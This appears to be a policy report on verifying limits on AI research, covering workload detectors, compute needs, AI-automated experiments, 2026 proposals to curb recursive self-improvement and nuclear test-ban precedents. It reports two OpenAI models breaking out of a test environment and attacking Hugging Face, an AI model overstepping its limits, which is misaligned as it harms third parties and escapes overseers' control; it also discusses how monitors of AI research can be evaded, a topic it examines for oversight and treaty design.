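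An AI model that can do research could do forbidden work for its users even if both the model and the chip it runs on are permitted. Scher would therefore have automated classifiers read users' requests, the model's tool use and its answers. Many AI companies already screen their services this way for other prohibited uses, such as help with biological weapons, and could fairly easily add AI research to the list. Proving to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every request would be much harder, and users or models might disguise what they are doing. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so the method gives high confidence only if inspectors monitor virtually every cluster that could run one.

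Reading everyone's conversations with AI is intrusive, even if software does the reading and refers only suspicious cases to people. A less intrusive check is to measure a chip's physical activity, such as its power draw, and infer what kind of work it is doing. Four experiments in 2026 tested this idea.

Rahman and Tajdari used the readings that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, memory use and power (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a sensor around a chip's power cables, so that an inspector would not have to trust readings that pass through the operator's software (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated the power use of an entire data center and looked for the regular rhythm of a training run (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre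 Power*, 2026). Kimpson taught a detector only what the declared work looks like and had it flag everything else (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026).

| Experiment | Tested on | Success rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 98.2% of runs classified correctly | 3.06% of runs that were not training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 recordings from one H200 chip | 97% of recordings classified correctly | Counted within the 3% of errors |
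| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centers | At least 96% of training runs detected | 1% |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 chip | At least 99.9% of five-second training samples detected | 0.6% of samples while the chip generated text, 0.1% while idle |

These are good results for such a young field, but they come mostly from single chips and simulations. Detection was weaker for some kinds of training that the experimenters had disguised. Kimpson's detector also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the recording is bad, the detector can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

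False alarms become a burden when inspectors monitor many chips. Kimpson's monitor, run continuously, raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. At that rate, monitoring 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together. That would work for a large training run, which uses many chips, but would help less in finding a small experiment on a few.

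These detectors may also fail to distinguish forbidden experiments from permitted ones. They can show that a chip is training a model when its owner said it was only running one, but the draft agreement allows a good deal of training, and both kinds of experiment may draw power in much the same way. Scher accepts that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be harder to enforce than a rule against all training. Baker and colleagues had already concluded that classifying work in this way was too coarse to do more than supplement other checks.

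Their other three layers are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on these, but that cheats could probably get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems. The security features of current chips are unlikely to be strong enough, and by their estimate replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Their assessment applies only to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it is fairly encouraging about checking limits on large training runs but is much less informative about small-scale research.

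### How much hardware research needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, listed 36 innovations that the developers of the two models had used in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how much hardware the researchers had.

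The inventors of the transformer, for example, used a single machine whose eight chips together had less than a tenth the capacity of one H100. Their experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which the MIRI draft requires permission for a training run.

Inspectors who watched only clusters above the draft's limit of 16 H100s would have missed at least half of this work. Scher described a stricter limit of eight in an August 2025 talk, but going back to it would make little difference. Barnett found that even doubling a cap only slightly changes the share of innovations it allows.

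The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, a cluster much easier for inspectors to find than one of 16. However, researchers may have used more hardware because they had more. Barnett expects that under a strict cap they would run smaller experiments and give up sooner on ideas that looked unpromising.

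The study also leaves out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so it understates how much compute researchers used. It excludes the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do to a model after pre-training, which may have needed less hardware.

A second study suggests that small clusters are less useful than Barnett's numbers imply. Earlier researchers had estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of this gain by changing one component of a small transformer at a time and measuring how much compute each modern technique saved. The techniques they tested together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. After adding other techniques from the literature, they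 put the total for small models at less than a hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gain to two changes that help more as models get bigger: the move from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to transformers, and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data. By their reconstruction, these changes explain 88% of the gain at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate extrapolates a long way, because the largest model in their scaling experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), compared with hundreds of billions in a leading model.

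If they are right, the headline figures greatly overstate how fast small-scale AI has improved. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5-fold a year, whereas a 22,000-fold gain is about 2.5-fold a year. Sixteen unmonitored chips would then take longer to become dangerous than they would at MIRI's threefold rate.

The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. Inventing the transformer took very little hardware, but much of its benefit appeared only when developers built far larger models with it. A secret team might therefore find the next such idea undetected, but then need a large cluster to learn how good it is and to exploit it. This strengthens the case for reviewing training runs on large clusters.

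*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for what Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have discovered methods that suit large models because they were building ever larger models. Under a treaty that capped compute, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work at small scale, and nobody knows how many they would find. Historical data cannot settle this, because compute grew throughout the period both studies cover.

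### When AI systems design the experiments

Every method that depends on watching people assumes that secret research needs a fair number of them. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn present evidence that this assumption is weakening. They tested whether AI models can decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, a skill they call experimental research taste.

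The test has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful requests. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate AI system writes and runs the code, and the model uses the results to plan the next experiment. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on a single H100 GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, many of whom had worked at leading AI companies and universities, and gave them the same coding system and limits. They used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

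Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, using computing time about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models on this test has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The experiments are small enough to fit easily under the draft's limit. Sixteen H100s running continuously could complete about 67 full-length attempts a week. This figure excludes the chips needed to run the AI researchers, so a secret project would need more hardware, along with a copy of a capable model.

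The result has limitations. Solutions to the test problems can be scored quickly and accurately, which is often not possible in frontier research. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although four problems are too few to be sure of the effect. The test also gives models a problem to work on, so it doesn't measure their ability to choose a good one.

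Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. Most of the better ones combined or adapted known techniques. The human experts invented nothing either, and 92% of their submissions only tuned or combined existing methods. Steady improvement from many small steps probably does not need unusual people, though an advance as important as the transformer still may. That steady improvement is MIRI's strongest reason for restricting research.

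This lowers the odds of finding a secret project. In the earlier illustration, a team of 287 had a 94% chance of exposure each year. If AI systems allowed ten people to do the same work, the chance would be just under 10%. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI takes over the engineering, a project will still need some people, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centers. These people could still reveal the project, but there would be fewer of them, and some might not know what the chips were for.

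However, automation would make declared companies easier to monitor. Inspectors could record everything an AI system doing research reads and writes, and Scher notes that intensive monitoring raises fewer legal and moral objections for AI systems than for people. AI systems could also serve as inspectors, and Baker and colleagues point out that a company could have an AI inspector's memory wiped after it had seen confidential code. Automation would therefore probably make inspectors' work easier where they already have access but harder elsewhere.

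### Chips that nobody has found

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem. A hidden cluster can run both experiments and the AI systems that design and code them. None of the methods for checking declared chips would apply to it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and asked which parts would fail first as violations required less computing power. They divide the task into keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, while the other two tasks remain possible even for small clusters. Inspectors could shut down a monitored site as a last resort, and so few factories make advanced chips that governments could track their output.

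Large sites are easier to monitor than small clusters. A cluster big enough to be detected reliably, about 10,000 H100s, draws about 10 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide are at least that large, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Based on their figures for larger clusters, 16 H100s would draw about 21 kilowatts, roughly a five-hundredth of 10 megawatts. On an electricity bill, such a cluster would look like ordinary office equipment.

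Sales records can fill some of the gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large sites it has located hold only 15% of the total. Of the 4.5 million chips it could not trace to a company, about 1.1 million are in China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Just 1% of those 4.5 million chips would be enough for about 2,800 secret clusters of 16, if each chip was as powerful as an H100. Epoch AI used public sources and concentrated on large sites, so governments with legal powers and spies could presumably trace many more chips.

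The parties would have to find existing chips only once, when the agreement began, provided that smugglers did not create new hidden stocks afterward. Until then, the parties could use the three non-proliferation measures in Scher's catalog, which aim to make hidden chips less useful by keeping capable AI models away from them. Governments could stop companies from building models that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of the training data and testing the finished model's research skills. If such models already exist, companies could choose not to publish them and guard them better against theft.

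Both approaches have serious weaknesses. Nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do, so a model that passed the tests might still be able to do forbidden research. Scher also doubts that company security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. At least one company already has a model that designs small experiments more efficiently than the best of Jaffe and Sherburn's experts, so a treaty signed now would be too late to keep such models from being developed and would have to stop them from spreading.

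## The 2026 calls to limit AI systems that build their successors

Governments and AI companies now openly discuss restricting one of the research steps that a treaty could forbid: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The fear is that each generation would build the next faster than people could, leaving no time to check whether the new system was safe.

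A rule against AI systems building their successors needs a careful definition, because AI companies have used AI to help build AI for years. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, which reserves the term "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can fully build their successors. Anthropic said it had not reached that point.

### How much of the research AI already does

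Three months later, Anthropic proposed ways to track how close AI systems are to building their successors, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. One measure is the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on a Claude model's judgment of whether a person or another Claude model was in charge of a task. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measure.

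The share does not measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research overall would go about 35% faster. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the speed directly. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Their main measure was an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

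METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and answers, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

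Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It is also unclear how well the finding applies to messier real-world work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he points out that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That is possible, but only if the trend in benchmark scores continues in kinds of work that the benchmarks barely test.

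Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. Treaty inspectors would have the same problem, since the best evidence about how AI speeds up research is also the information a rival would most want.

In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR was unsure even though it had seen a private version of the company's report and a good deal of other internal data. Two rival governments would probably have more trouble determining whether a model had crossed a threshold than a cooperative company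 and its chosen evaluator.

### Six proposals

Six texts from 2026 show how differently people would respond.

In July more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and experts from the leading AI companies, met at the Vatican and adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), known as the Rome Declaration. Much of it is about nuclear weapons, but in one sentence the participants asked that no organization start, and no government permit, "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" without the means to monitor such systems and halt them if necessary. They also called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI (the most capable systems).

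Less than two weeks later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party able to check that everyone did, and that they did not want a pause (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

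In September, leaders and ministers from about 20 countries signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. The signatories want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The call does not mention recursive self-improvement.

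Three days later, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*, signed by a group of civil society organizations, asked governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. The signatories objected that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and asked governments to replace these limits with a common, independently verified threshold.

The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules.

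On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a proposed American law. The law would include a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one.

| Text | What it would limit | Who decides | How developers show compliance | Penalty | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome Declaration | Fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it | Developers and governments | Verification and evaluations, without details | None for this step | When those means exist |
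| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | The US government, working with others | Tools that do not exist yet | None | Not stated |
| Leaders' call | No particular step | Companies, governments and perhaps a new institution | Testing before release, independent evaluation | None | Not stated |
| AI Safety Connect | Self-improvement beyond a common threshold | Governments and an independent authority | Independent audits | Enforcement powers and liability, without details | When it can be done safely |
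| Amodei | Using a much stronger new model to improve later ones | A qualified government agency | Outside testing, evaluators inside companies | The authorities could block training or release | After 60 to 90 days for each model, or longer if the agency decides |
| Sanders and Casar | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | A new federal agency | Monitoring and model reviews | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" | The pause ends once rules are in place; the ban is permanent |

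The two American proposals are the most specific, presumably because a national law can rely on existing courts and police. The four international texts leave the hard questions about inspection and punishment to later negotiations. Signatories of the employees' letter openly acknowledge that the world lacks the necessary tools.

The proposals also differ on who has to act for research to continue. Under the civil society statement, research stays limited until someone shows that it is safe, as in the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. Amodei's rule lets work resume automatically unless the agency extends the wait. This avoids having to agree on a condition for ending the wait, but it favors developers if the agency doesn't act.

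Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. This standard is much lower than being far more capable than humans at everything, and today's best models may already meet it on some readings. Reason magazine raised this problem in November 2026, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. It also reported that Casar now considers a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

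Even the narrower version may not pass. Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors presented it, and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The Democrats did well in the November midterm elections, which may improve the bill's chances in Congress, but Trump remains president.

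### What "fully automated" leaves out

The wording of the Rome Declaration does not cover most of what companies do today. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August, but people supervised it, so the work was not fully automated. It would still not be fully automated if Claude led 95% and an engineer's only job was to approve each training run.

A fully automated project would still comply if its developer had the means to monitor and halt it, and every leading company would probably say it has them. Inspectors should not take a company's word for this, because being able to halt a system is of little use if the company doesn't know the system is misbehaving. In July, for example, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI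 linked it to its own tests.

*Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration by the campaign Stop the Race to Replace Humans, uses similar wording to oppose AI designed so that it can "autonomously self-improve". The declaration is a little broader because it has no exception for developers who can halt the system, but its scope still depends on what counts as autonomous.

More governments might sign an agreement with such narrow language, because it forbids something that almost nobody defends. Amodei himself wrote that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. A shared norm against this would be worth having.

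As a treaty limit, though, the rule applies very late. A company or state could automate nearly everything while obeying it, then break it by removing the last few human approvals. The breakout time might be hours. A useful limit has to apply early enough for the other parties to respond.

### Where a checkable line could lie

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies use AI to make calculations on their chips more efficient or to write code that filters data. At the other, each model builds the next with no human involvement. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology, examines how to distinguish routine development from actual recursive self-improvement.

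One option is to cap the share of research that AI leads, for instance at 50%. This measure closely matches the concern, and Anthropic already publishes a figure for it. But a company could lower its measured share by having employees formally direct work they barely understand, or by dividing tasks differently. Inspectors would need a common definition of "leading" and access to the underlying records, and they could hardly rely on ratings by the company's own models.

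Governments could instead limit the pace of progress, for example by barring companies from improving their models at more than twice the historical rate. METR's assessment shows how hard that would be to enforce, because reasonable choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A company accused of breaking the rule could choose a method that cleared it. The measurement also comes only after the faster research has produced its results.

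A waiting period seems easier to check. Amodei's proposal, as quoted by Häggström in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), would bar a company for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models, and an agency could extend the period substantially. Inspectors would have to know when the company finished training the model and what people used it for during the waiting period. They could learn this from logs, and the methods for monitoring AI use described earlier would help.

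How much the wait would slow a company depends on how much better the new model is at research, since its employees can keep working with the old one. If the new model would speed research up by a factor of s, a wait of w days sets the company back by

w(1 − 1/s) days.

If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, a 60-day wait sets the company back 10 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 15. If the new model triples the pace, the same waits set the company back 40 and 60 days. The rule would therefore slow research little at first and more as AI took over the work, which is sensible for a speed limit.

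Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. By the same formula, Anthropic loses about two days per model at a 20% speedup. It also postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). For now, that postponement probably sets Anthropic back more than the 14-day rule does.

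Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. The waits would then add only 84 days, even if AI made no progress during them. He also thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do. His criticism of the 14 days is fair, but it applies less to a legally required wait that an agency could lengthen.

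The waiting period also has gaps. Someone must decide which models are significantly more capable, and a company could try to avoid the rule by releasing many small improvements. Anthropic's version also allows the new model to do safety and security research, as Parekh explains in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). That exception is reasonable, since waiting is meant to give safety work time to catch up. But a method for making models follow instructions better can also make them more capable, so inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each project.

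More importantly, the rule works only where inspectors have access. Amodei would place evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees, an arrangement sometimes used in banking supervision. The evaluators could tell whether Anthropic kept to the waiting period, but not whether a secret government laboratory did.

### The case against a slowdown

The Trump administration has objected to Amodei's plans. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the November proposal "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Rich companies can afford audits and evaluations more easily than small competitors can, and a speed limit could help whoever is ahead stay there.

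In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race for customers and investors is dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company is winning it. He doesn't think the industry should police itself.

The proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare small start-ups but not a large rival about to catch up. Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. Besides delaying its next model, it has paused general releases of new frontier models and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to Parekh. These steps don't prove that its motives are pure. But the charge of regulatory capture is mostly about who writes the rules and who benefits, and it doesn't show that recursive self-improvement is safe. Governments could answer the charge by giving the decisions to an independent agency.

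On November 18 the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, had already warned governments against shielding AI companies from liability in return for cooperation. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), he asked governments to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately and to invest in hardware that could verify a deal between the United States and China.

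China is the more serious difficulty. Americans who oppose a slowdown argue that it would hand China the lead. Amodei largely shares this concern. He supports slowing down but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

If only the United States required a legal wait, it could lose much of that lead. If each new model tripled the pace of research and companies trained three a year, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each model would set them back 120 to 180 days a year. If each model sped up research by only 20%, the setback would be 30 to 45 days. The American argument against a modest speed limit is therefore weak today, but it would grow stronger as models sped up research more, which is also when the limit would begin to matter.

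The argument also depends on Chinese companies keeping up their pace if American ones slowed down. In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reported in November 2026 (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*) that an American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. If the official is right, slower progress in the United States would also slow China. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one of several factors. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

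In June, Goldstein (2026) doubted in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that China would join a pause. He wrote that China had shown some interest in safeguards, but largely to reduce the American advantage. In September, during a state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would not limit research, but the move shows that both governments consider some AI risks worth discussing with each other.

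In its June report, as quoted by Goldstein, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The company added that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. Earlier arms control systems took decades to build, and Anthropic does not think there is that much time.

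Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma in July (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The public statements fit a stag hunt at least as well, in which each company prefers restraint as long as its rivals also hold back. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies might have to pace development, and Amodei asks everyone to wait much longer than Anthropic will wait alone. A company with stag hunt preferences would behave this way, but so would one that wanted to look responsible while expecting no agreement. Only a binding and verifiable offer would distinguish the two.

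### Who has signed, and the UN's deadline

So far, the governments that matter most have not made such an offer. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join the leaders' call in September, according to *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

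On November 9, France produced its own text, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), whose signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Paris Call provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common risk limits.

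Two weeks later, on November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A Secretary-General cannot make states negotiate, so the outcome depends on governments, above all those of the United States and China.

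A year would be quick for a treaty, but at the current rate companies would release about three more generations of models before the deadline. Campaigners had hoped for an earlier date. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, they asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, according to AI Safety Connect.

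## The nuclear test bans: a forbidden step that can be detected from afar

The closest precedent for forbidding a single research step is the ban on nuclear test explosions, which is set out in two treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions everywhere. Neither treaty forbids owning nuclear weapons or doing research on them.

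Countries have set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since 1945, nearly all before the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). Floyd (2026), who heads the organization that monitors the ban, told the UN General Assembly in August that fewer than 12 had been detected by his network or announced by governments in the three decades since. India, Pakistan and North Korea carried them out, and none has signed the treaty.

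### Why governments banned the explosion

Radioactive fallout was governments' first reason to restrict nuclear testing. *30 years later* (2026), an article from IPPNW, an international medical movement against nuclear weapons, traces the 1963 treaty to protests over the harm testing did to health and the environment.

A ban on all weapons research would have been much harder to agree on. The nuclear powers meant to keep their weapons and needed scientists to maintain them. Inspectors would have had to work inside the laboratories that held each country's most valuable secrets, and to distinguish research on bombs from research on reactors.

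Test explosions were easier to single out. Designers could not rely on a new kind of hydrogen bomb until they had set one off, so a test ban would hold back new weapons without laboratory inspections. One purpose given in the preamble of the 1996 treaty is to constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons and end the development of advanced new types. A test ban does less against simple weapons, which may not need testing. The United States had not tested the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

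### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete test ban in 1958. Underground tests were the obstacle because small explosions looked much like earthquakes on the seismographs used to detect them from other countries. In 1959 the American physicist Albert Latter argued that a tester could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

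The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded inspections as a licence to spy. By early 1963 the United States had lowered its demand from 20 inspections a year to seven, while Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered two or three.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have verified much without better seismographs. If, for illustration, 100 tremors a year in the Soviet Union had remained unexplained, three inspections would have checked 3% of them and seven would have checked 7%. Cutting the number of unexplained tremors to ten would have improved detection far more than raising the number of inspections from three to seven.

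That July the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and, in less than two weeks, finished a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Explosions there are hard to hide, so each government could rely on its own sensors, and the treaty doesn't provide for inspections.

After the 1963 treaty, the tests moved underground. As IPPNW points out, all the nuclear powers used underground testing to keep developing new weapons. The treaty made the air cleaner but did little to slow the arms race, since well over half of all nuclear tests in history came after it.

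In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons (the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT). According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the US Senate had still not approved the agreement during the Reagan administration, amid arguments about Soviet cheating. To enforce such a limit, outsiders have to measure the size of an explosion as well as detect it, which is difficult because the same bomb produces a stronger or weaker signal depending on the rock around it. A ban on all explosions avoids arguments about size, but countries can still disagree about whether explosions too small to detect have taken place.

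### How the monitoring network works

The 1996 treaty created an international network so that governments would not have to depend on their own intelligence services. The CTBT Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs it. When complete, the network will have 321 stations in four groups, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*:

- 170 seismic stations, which measure shock waves in the ground;
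- 11 hydroacoustic stations, which pick up sound waves in the oceans;
- 60 infrasound stations, which pick up very low-frequency sound in the air;
- 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

Sixteen laboratories help analyze the samples. By August 2026 the organization had certified 293 of the stations and 15 of the laboratories (Kosherbayev and Floyd, 2026, *Joint Statement*).

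Seismic stations are the first to detect an underground test. The shock waves reach different stations at different times, so analysts can calculate where they started. The shape of the waves also helps analysts tell explosions from earthquakes, because an explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, while an earthquake makes two blocks of rock slide past each other.

To confirm that an explosion was nuclear, analysts need to detect radioactive gas, usually xenon, because seismic waves cannot show this. The gas may seep up through the rock and drift for thousands of kilometers, so analysts use weather data to work out where it came from. The CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime* describes how a data center in Vienna screens the measurements automatically, has experts review them and sends both the raw data and the analysis to all members. The member states, rather than the organization,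 decide whether a test took place.

North Korea's six nuclear tests have been trials of the network's ability to detect explosions. The table draws on the CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* and its reports on the individual tests. The yields are estimates that Yao and colleagues published in 2018, as listed in core-man's *North Korea Nuclear Tests*.

| Test | Estimated yield (kilotons) | Stations that recorded it | Radioactive xenon |
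|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 0.5 | 22 seismic | Found two weeks later in Canada, 7,500 km away |
| May 2009 | 8 | 61 seismic | None found |
| February 2013 | 14 | 94 seismic, 2 infrasound | Found 55 days later in Japan, with lower levels in Russia |
| January 2016 | 11 | 77 seismic | Inconclusive |
| September 2016 | 18 | More than 100 in all | None reported |
| September 2017 | 109 | 131 seismic, 2 hydroacoustic, 1 infrasound | None found |

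The network has an excellent record of detecting explosions. It detected North Korea's first test, which was tiny by nuclear standards, when only 60% of the network was working. In 2013 members had the first data in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test (CTBTO, 2013). Analysts placed the 2017 explosion within an area of 109 square kilometers (CTBTO, *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test*, 2017), well under the 1,000 that the treaty allows inspectors to search.

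Proof that the explosions were nuclear was much rarer. The network detected xenon that could clearly be linked to a test only twice. It did so after the smallest explosion but not after the largest. How much gas escapes depends on the rock and on how well the testers seal the tunnel. Experts inferred that less than a thousandth of the xenon from the 2009 test had escaped.

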